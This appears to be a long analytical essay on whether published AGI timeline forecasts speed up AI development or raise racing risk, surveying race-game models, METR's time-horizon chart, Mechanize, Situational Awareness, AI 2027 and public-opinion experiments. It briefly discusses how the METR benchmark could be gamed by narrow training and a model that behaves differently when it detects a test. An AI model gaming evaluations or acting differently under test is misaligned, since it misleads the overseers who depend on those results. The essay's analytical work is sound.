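| $410 billion | 43 days | 22 days |
| $725 billion | 25 days | 12 days |

The table is only an illustration, because the values of a are invented and the two larger totals include data centres that serve customers and do ordinary cloud computing. Still, in this model the size of the field matters more than how quickly returns diminish. An extra $10 billion speeds up a $10 billion field far more than one where spending is already in the hundreds of billions. With spending at $725 billion and a at 0.5, a forecast would have to attract about $170 billion a year in extra spending to bring the milestone forward by six months.

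Venture firms can't supply that much, so a forecast would have to change the budgets of the largest technology companies. Their engineers know what unreleased models can do and have little to learn from METR. This supports Christiano's argument, but the companies' shareholders are outsiders. If shareholders reward AI spending because they have seen the chart, executives may spend more even though they learned nothing from it. This seems to be the most plausible way for the chart to have a large effect through investment, and the New York Times article hints at it, but nobody seems to have measured it.

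### Recruits and founders

Forecasts can also draw people into AI work. A student who expects AGI in five years may study machine learning instead of medicine, and an engineer may leave a bank to join an AI company. This speeds up AI development if the newcomer contributes more than the person the company would have hired instead. The gain could be large at a company that can't find enough capable researchers, but it is small at one that already has ten good applicants for each job. Nobody has counted how many people entered the field because of a published forecast. Sequoia's essay encourages founders to build around agents, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed careers.

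The best-known claim about recruitment is that early warnings about AI helped inspire the companies that now lead the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, started arguing in the early 2000s that machines smarter than humans were possible and could be catastrophic. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding when few took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Separate evidence supports the claim about DeepMind, whose founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

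Altman's statement is better evidence than a citation, because he helped to found OpenAI and was explaining why it was founded. But he was writing more than seven years later about one of his company's harshest critics, and may have been partly teasing him. It's also hard to know how much later a similar laboratory would otherwise have appeared. Neural networks improved strikingly from 2012, and Google already had its own group working on them, so researchers and investors had other reasons to be interested in AI.

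The claim is therefore plausible, especially for DeepMind, but it provides little evidence about whether forecasts of dates speed up AI development. Yudkowsky's warnings mainly conveyed the idea that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. That idea was new to most investors in 2010, though investors in 2026 have heard it many times. The field was also small enough in 2010 for a few investors to make a difference, as in the first row of the table.

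### Research aimed at the chart

A famous measurement can influence what researchers work on. This would speed up AI if companies moved people onto the measured skill because of the chart, and if that skill helped produce further progress. The second condition is easy to meet for METR's tests, which mostly cover software engineering and AI research, because a system that does these well can help build its successor.

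The first condition is harder to establish. According to the New York Times article, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, which is evidence that they care about the results. But the differences between their scores may mean little. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR says in its note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

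*How to game the METR plot* explains how a company could raise its score. During 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length, and METR had published descriptions of what such tasks involve. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could create or buy similar problems and train a model on them, and the model's horizon would rise noticeably if it solved one or two more tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours.

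The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this. Its author thinks they have other reasons to train on these skills, and points out that OpenAI openly targets them for Codex, its coding product. On this view, the companies' priorities raise the scores, and the chart has little influence on those priorities. The post also attributed the exponential trend to the shape of the curve that METR fits. A METR employee replied by showing that a different curve also produces an exponential trend. Their exchange did not resolve the concern that METR tests the same skills that companies are working to improve.

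METR explains in its note that companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and METR needs such tasks too, so the two sets tend to resemble each other. METR keeps most of its tasks private to make direct copying harder. If a company did train narrowly on close copies, its score would rise without much improvement in its models, and real progress would probably slow slightly because the company would have less time for more useful work. The chart speeds up AI only if companies respond by making their models better at long tasks in general. The researcher who regrets his METR task believes that companies aim for higher scores and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress, but he gives no example of a company that changed its research plans to do so.

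### Epoch AI and Mechanize

People who measure AI progress also learn skills that AI companies want. In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues list one of the 25 authors at Anthropic and another at a company called Ohm Chip, and note that both did the work at METR. These affiliations don't show whether either of them went on to make AI more capable, and Anthropic also employs safety researchers. People also move from AI companies to measurement. Beth Barnes did safety research at OpenAI before she co-founded METR.

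In the most controversial case, three forecasters, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left Epoch AI in April 2025 to start Mechanize. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director from the beginning. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI systems learn to do ordinary jobs. Its eventual aim was to automate the whole economy, which its founders wanted to happen as soon as possible because they thought it would create enormous wealth.

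Many people in AI safety were angry. Epoch had received money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, two funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and critics felt that this money had helped train people who were now speeding AI up. They also worried that researchers, who had shared information with Epoch believing it would be used to understand AI, might be less open with forecasters in future. Some suggested that forecasters should accept professional restrictions on how they use what they learn, as doctors and lawyers do. Others thought Epoch should have avoided certain projects, such as tests of how well AI systems operate computers.

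The founders' defenders replied that the founders had never hidden their doubts about AI risk and were acting on sincere beliefs. They also questioned whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. One Epoch employee argued that if forecasting groups hired only committed safety advocates, they would create an intellectual bubble and their forecasts would suffer. Another objection was that a general rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer dislikes would also apply to people who leave OpenAI over safety concerns and then criticise the company. Many startups promise to automate work, so it was unclear why this one would noticeably affect the pace of AI.

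The critics had a reasonable complaint about how funders' money was used, but they didn't identify any confidential information the founders had taken or any promise the founders had broken. The objection about former OpenAI employees is also strong. A narrow rule about confidential information seems workable, but a rule about using general knowledge would be very hard to enforce and might silence the wrong people.

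Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch but supported faster AI development. He had helped start the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had since become less worried about a violent AI takeover. He also wanted his friends and older relatives to live long enough to benefit from AI. Before Mechanize existed, he had acknowledged that some of Epoch's publications plausibly speed up AI, including FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and a paper on distributed training, in which many processors share the work of training a model. He thought this drawback was worth accepting for reliable evidence that would improve decisions elsewhere.

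Mechanize is a poor example of a published forecast date speeding up AI. The founders seem to have expected AI to transform the economy over a few decades, later than many of their critics expected, so a belief that AGI was almost here was not their reason for starting the company. Their experience at Epoch is a more likely link between forecasting and Mechanize, because testing AI systems and training AI agents both require realistic tasks and a way to score the results. The founders probably gained skills and contacts at Epoch that helped them start Mechanize, although they might have gained these at an AI company instead.

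## How rivals respond to news of how close they are

A forecast could make AI more dangerous without making it arrive much sooner. Safety work takes time and staff that a company could use to build a more capable system. If the company believes a very valuable prize is near and a rival is close behind, it may cut back on safety to get there first. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, and their models give different results on whether better information increases the danger.

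### A race that the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team's safety level is s, its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

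Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is 2, for example, the largest possible gap in ability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

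Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. They compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own ("no information"), only their own ("private information"), or everyone's ("public information").

### Two teams, worked through

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time, but its AI would work in only 90% of those cases. Its overall chance of success would fall from 50% to about 49%, so it would be worse off.

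If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks because they probably can't win otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.6, and a rival with 0.9 chooses 0.45. The stronger team wins 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40% chance of disaster.

Now suppose both teams can see both numbers. If the leader kept its safety at 0.6, the rival would lower its own to just under 0.3 and win, because it places no value on the leader's success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3. That raises its score to 0.9, which the rival could match only by dropping every precaution. Learning how close they are therefore raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

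But if the rival's capability were only 0.1, the leader could take full precautions and still win. Public information would then reduce the chance of disaster from 40% to zero. In general, the leader's safety level under public information is its lead divided by e, up to 1.

Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

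| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowledge an *information hazard*, a harm that comes from people knowing something true. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low, as in the last row. They therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in some situations and keep it secret in others, although secrecy may damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

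### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

The rule that the highest score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the 2013 model but give the lower-scoring side a chance:

P(side 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k is a side's capability minus its safety level, as before, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, which sets how much a small lead matters. When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win. A side with a lead of 0.3 in k wins 57% of the time when m is 1, 82% when m is 5 and 95% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the leader always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in a new field, where nobody is sure which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a technology refines an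 existing one.

Two equally capable rivals who know they are equal, with enmity at 1 and both at full safety, each have a 50% chance of success. If m is 1, a side that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins 52.5% of the time, but its chance of success falls to 47%, so it has no reason to cut. If m is 10, a side that makes the same cut wins 73% of the time, and its chance of success rises to 66%. The other side then has a reason to cut too, and the equilibrium safety level is only 0.2.

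Public information is the most dangerous case only in highly decisive races. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, this holds above a decisiveness of m = 6, the level at which a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. Below that level, private information is the most dangerous. As decisiveness falls, close rivals who can see each other soon become careful again, because cutting corners gains them little. Rivals who can't see each other become careful more slowly, because a side that knows it is weak still has reason to take risks.

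The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a lagging laboratory could have an accident while testing an unfinished system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Weaker sides then have some reason to be more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But each side also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave the work to the other, much as countries do with cutting carbon emissions. The second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous. For instance, with no information and enmity at 1, if responsibility for safety is split equally instead of resting entirely with the winner, both sides choose half as much safety, unless they were already at the maximum.

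In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results while still investing significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the laboratories might have invested even more in safety without the competition. The historical evidence is also limited. Their example of public information between close rivals is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, after which the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite within four months. The example shows that news of a rival's success can speed up a programme, but it is less informative about safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. They also warn readers not to rely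 too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

In both models each side chooses its safety level once, so neither side can reward its rival for holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and if either firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race at full speed. When it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with the threshold are both equilibria, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

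If profits grow by 30% a year when both firms race, and the threshold rises at half their top speed, keeping to the threshold lowers that growth by 15 percentage points. Both firms therefore do better by holding back together if racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 15% a year. The risk must be very high before restraint is more profitable, but the model includes only the firms' lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

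Openness helps preserve the truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking the truce more tempting. The 2013 model reaches the opposite conclusion about close rivals, partly because the rivals in it cannot respond to each other over time.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead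 of 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent did. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

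### What a timeline tells rivals

These models apply poorly to published timelines. They describe what happens when a team learns its own or its rivals' current capability, but a forecast of AGI in 2030 gives every team the same information about the future and doesn't show who is ahead. The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. also fix the number of competitors and their resources in advance, so they leave out any new investment that a forecast attracts.

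Published measurements show companies how close their rivals are more directly than forecasts do. METR's time-horizon chart places competing companies' models on one scale, so a company can roughly compare its models with its rivals'. But the chart includes only models that METR has been able to test, and a rival may have a better one in private.

A timeline could still affect a race indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to the no-information case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Teams could learn this from a convincing forecast, and in the worked example that would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. This effect is probably much smaller now that the companies have seen for years how their models improve.

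A forecast that AGI is near could also make a small lead seem more important. A competitor one year behind has plenty of time to catch up if AGI is 30 years away, but may not if it is two years away. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to reason this way, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it increased funding enormously. The forecast may have prompted the increase, but the United States had also just entered the war, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

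The third possibility is that a forecast raises the stakes. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, enmity can be high because two countries hate each other or because losing the race would leave one of them much weaker. A forecast that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others therefore increases enmity in this sense, even if relations between the countries haven't changed. A forecast that emphasises the danger of disaster may instead make restraint more attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

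### *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay by a former OpenAI safety researcher, is the best-known forecast to combine a near date with a call for national competition. Aschenbrenner described American industry preparing to spend trillions of dollars on computing and electricity, and he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. As Lawfare reported, he argued that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought the United States would be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party if it was lucky, and in a war if it was not.

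He also argued that keeping a healthy lead would be decisive for safety. The 2013 model partly supports this, because a leader who is far ahead can take more precautions. But the model takes the lead as given. A country that tries to widen its lead has to move faster, and its rival may do the same, leaving both with fewer precautions and the same gap between them.

Critics objected that the essay helps to create the contest it predicts, because governments that come to see AI as a struggle for national survival will act accordingly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue more generally against racing, because the United States might lose, fear of a rival's sudden advantage could cause a war, and whoever wins might lose control of the AI. They add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

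Evidence that people read the essay is easier to find than evidence that it changed what they did. Aalborg University set parts of it as required reading for a course. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its investments are based on his forecast, but $1.5 billion is about 0.2% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

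The essay's effect on government policy is much harder to establish. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. The recommendation closely resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but the timing alone doesn't show that he inspired it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, which suggests that many insiders already held similar views.

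American officials also worried about Chinese AI long before 2024. Transformer traces the fear of losing a race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly out of concern about AGI. If forecasts contributed to that policy, they led a government to try to slow its rival as well as advance its own industry.

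The Trump administration talks about winning the AI race even though some of its advisers reject short timelines. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI distracting and harmful. For officials like him, winning means getting the world to use American technology. Their enthusiasm for the race can't come from a belief that AGI is near, which is another reason to doubt that it depended on Aschenbrenner's forecast.

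### Does talk of a race make one worse?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an actual AI race and describing AI as a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. Their concern, published six years before Aschenbrenner's essay, applies even when nobody predicts when the race will end.

Transformer gives examples of people using the race to argue against safety rules. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. R1 can't have caused that decision, but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump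 had been right to revoke the order.

The article also argues that Americans misunderstand China's aims. China's main national AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and its government hasn't centralised computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support for his earlier warning. If it is right about China, though, the models suggest that talk of a close race could do real harm. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can take the time to be careful, but it loses that reason for caution if it is persuaded that the rival is close.

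Defenders of race rhetoric can reply that the rivalry is real and that ignoring it won't end it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that the language partly reflects real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambitions. A country that overlooks its rivals could lose the lead that would have let it be cautious. Hurrying might even be safer if the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody is sure who is ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debates whether that period or the race itself is the greater risk.

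This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the race is entirely made up, but it doesn't justify exaggerating a rival's progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

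## How safety researchers, the public and governments respond

A forecast that powerful AI is near can lead people to race to build it, but it can also persuade a foundation to pay for safety research, a company to improve its security, or a government to write rules. Some of these responses increase the amount of safety work people finish before powerful AI arrives, while others slow AI development and leave more time for that work.

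| What a forecast might change | Does this add safety work? | Does this slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety funding and recruitment | Yes | Slightly, if the recruits would otherwise have built AI |
| The choice of safety research | It redirects existing work | No |
| Precautions tied to dangerous capabilities | Yes | Sometimes, if a company holds a model back |
| Public concern | Only if it leads to donations, recruits or new policy | Only if it leads to new policy |
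| Regulation | Yes, if it requires tests or pays for an institute | Often |
| A pause | Only if people use the time well | Yes |

### Money, staff and research plans

A forecast can increase safety spending before AGI arrives even if it attracts no new donors. Suppose a foundation has $700 million for AI safety and expects AGI in 35 years. If it spreads the money evenly, it spends $20 million a year. If a forecast convinces it to plan for seven years instead, it spends $100 million a year. If AGI does arrive in seven years, safety researchers will have received $700 million instead of $140 million. But if AGI takes 35 years, the foundation will have run out of money 28 years before it arrives.

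Nobody seems to have measured how much safety funding or recruitment results from published forecasts. The beliefs of people who already work on AI safety are poor evidence of this effect, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join the field. Safety researchers would therefore tend to expect AGI soon even if no forecast had ever recruited anyone.

Forecasts also affect what safety researchers work on, sometimes for the worse. Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, says she has seen people give up projects that might reach their peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turn out to be worse. She thinks they treat the median forecast for AI's arrival as a deadline, as if unfinished work had no value and AI couldn't arrive later.

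A simple example supports her. Suppose a researcher's project produces one unit of useful work in its first year, two in its second, three in its third, and so on. The researcher could switch to a project that produces two units every year, but finding it would take six months, which leaves only one unit for the first year. If AI arrives after two years, both choices have produced three units. After three years the original project is ahead by 6 units to 5, and after five years by 15 to 9. A forecast matters much more for work that is useless until someone finishes it, such as a secure chip that takes six years to develop.

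### Getting ready for dangerous capabilities

Several AI companies have promised to add precautions once their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They need tests to establish that a model has reached that point, but they can use forecasts to decide when to start preparing. If securing a data centre against foreign spies takes two years, and a company expects to have a model worth stealing in 2028, it has to start in 2026.

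In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues that developers who underestimate their systems probably won't invest enough in precautions. The security a laboratory needs depends largely on how much harm a stolen model could do, and therefore on the capabilities of its current and next models. Even careful developers might wrongly assume, for example, that a model can't distinguish a test from the real world, and then trust its good behaviour in tests.

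Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that advance knowledge is less useful than it may appear. He started from David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. People who try to govern a technology tend to act either too early, when they know too little, or too late, when it is harder to change anything. Brundage doubted that forecasts could provide enough early information to resolve this dilemma.

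Brundage's evidence came from his own job. He and his colleagues had been highly confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to analyse the risks of each system, coordinate with other organisations, and alert those who had paid no attention to the earlier predictions. He also thought forecasters had already done much of their most useful work by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He later wrote that he no longer stood by the post.

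The example is good evidence that a correct forecast doesn't replace studying a system once it exists. It is weaker evidence against publishing forecasts, because the trouble arose partly from outsiders ignoring the predictions, and clearer forecasts might have reached more of them. Some preparation also takes a long time but requires very little detail about future systems. For example, a company can start securing its data centres without knowing exactly what its 2028 model will do.

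### Why outsiders might learn the most

Christiano expects published results to help safety more than they speed up AI, partly because such results mostly inform people outside the field, including most lawmakers.

Christiano also argues that policy depends more on clarity and consensus than investment does. He thinks getting more people excited about AI brings diminishing returns, because many are already building it as fast as they can. An investor can put money into AI even if everyone around him thinks he is a fool, whereas a law needs a majority. Christiano adds that clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. His "wild guess" is that sharing information about AI capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm, but he doesn't show how he got that ratio.

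The argument is about measurements, and it applies less well to forecasts of dates. A test can settle whether a model can break into a computer network. But when one forecast puts AGI three years away and large surveys of researchers give dates decades later, the timing remains in dispute, and politicians can cite whichever forecast they prefer.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders change their minds about AI risk more than experts do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard about *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The audience's median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause such a catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more (the correlation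 between familiarity and change was −0.38). By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that short readings on AI risk made no significant difference to their views.

The comparison is rough because a live event is likely to be more persuasive than a short reading, and people who spend an evening at a talk on AI risk aren't typical outsiders, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. They also answered the second survey right after the event, and some may have changed their minds again within a week. Neither study tested forecasts of dates.

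Outsiders also differ in how soon they expect AGI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that Americans expected it sooner than either prediction markets or recent expert surveys did. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), most Swedish respondents thought AGI would never arrive, and only 12% expected it within ten years, though the wording of the question may have made them more sceptical. As in the worked example, people's response to a forecast depends on what they expected before reading it, so a forecast of AGI in 2035 could alarm a typical Swede and reassure many Americans.

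### Do earlier dates alarm the public?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test, an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no timeline.

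In Menon and Zhang's study, shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying a universal basic income. The three groups that read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, so hearing about the threat at all seems to have mattered more than hearing that it was close. Their policy preferences were no different from the control group's.

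The experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points in support for a policy, which might still matter in a close vote. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly eight points.

Participants may also have found the earliest date hard to believe. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, so the group given that date read that AI could take over a wide range of jobs within about two years. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, and the researchers suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible. People might react differently to a 2030 forecast now that many more of them have seen AI agents at work.

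The experiment draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people think concretely about close events and abstractly about distant ones. The theory is one reason to expect a nearer danger to feel more pressing. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026) tested the theory in many laboratories at once and found only limited evidence for its predictions. They tested abstract thinking, not fear, but their findings make Menon and Zhang's result less surprising.

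Warnings about AI can slightly raise people's estimates of its danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

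Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign of this. Participants worried more about the present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. Forecasts that warn about 2030 therefore probably don't distract people from today's problems.

Concern also has to become political pressure before it affects policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to build a public movement for AI regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about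 dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. They think that underestimating exponential growth makes *AI 2027* in particular feel unrealistic to ordinary readers.

These reasons are plausible, but jobs may not be as promising a theme as the message test suggests. Menon and Zhang's forecasts were all about jobs, and they didn't change policy preferences. A long campaign with familiar examples might do better than one short text. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a partial counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion, but point out that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

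Elmore's main objection to timelines is that people need to hear that AI is dangerous and that they can do something about it, and new estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive add little to this message. She thinks dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. A reader replied that most people, including many who will make important decisions, still don't believe very powerful AI could arrive within a decade. He thought empirical forecasts had already drawn governments' attention, and that a specific date can counter a vague feeling that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done.

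The experiments favour Elmore's view of the general public, since people responded somewhat to the danger but little to the date. They are much weaker evidence about officials, who may spend hours on a forecast and discuss it with advisers. Elmore herself accepts that a careful estimate can be worth making for outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In its story, AI systems take over most of the research at a fictional American company called OpenBrain during 2027, while China steals one of the company's models and stays close behind. The race tempts both countries to neglect safety. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which development slows down.

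*AI 2027* says that it aims for accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote denies any attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events don't happen. But the scenario was meant to influence what people believed. It was intended to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and there were prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the draft to make it more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get critics to explain exactly where they disagreed.

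*AI 2027* was meant as a warning, but a reader can accept its date and ignore the warning. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes such scenarios as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the belief that AGI is imminent. A belief in short timelines can lead the same people to both safety work and investment in AI. Jonas Vollmer, a member of the *AI 2027* team, is a venture capitalist at a firm that invested early in Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting".

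The scenario reached influential people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommended it as a way to notice important questions. US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

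One critic saw this as proof that *AI 2027* had failed. He argued that the scenario spends so much time on the arms race with China that readers who don't already care about AI safety come away worried about losing. A defender replied that American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so Vance could hardly have got that view from the scenario. The defender thought it was an excellent result that a vice president hadn't immediately dismissed a pause.

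Vance's interview with Douthat is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached a senior official, but weak evidence that it changed his mind in either direction. Vance would probably have worried about China anyway. Douthat was the one who raised the idea of a pause, and Vance might have given the same answer without having read the scenario. Nobody seems to have traced a law, a budget or a company's decision to *AI 2027*.

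*AI 2027* also seems to have had little effect on the wider public. In search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected, interest in "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. That was more than four months after *AI 2027* came out. Search data can easily miss a small group of influential readers, but they would probably have shown a mass reaction.

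### When the date moves

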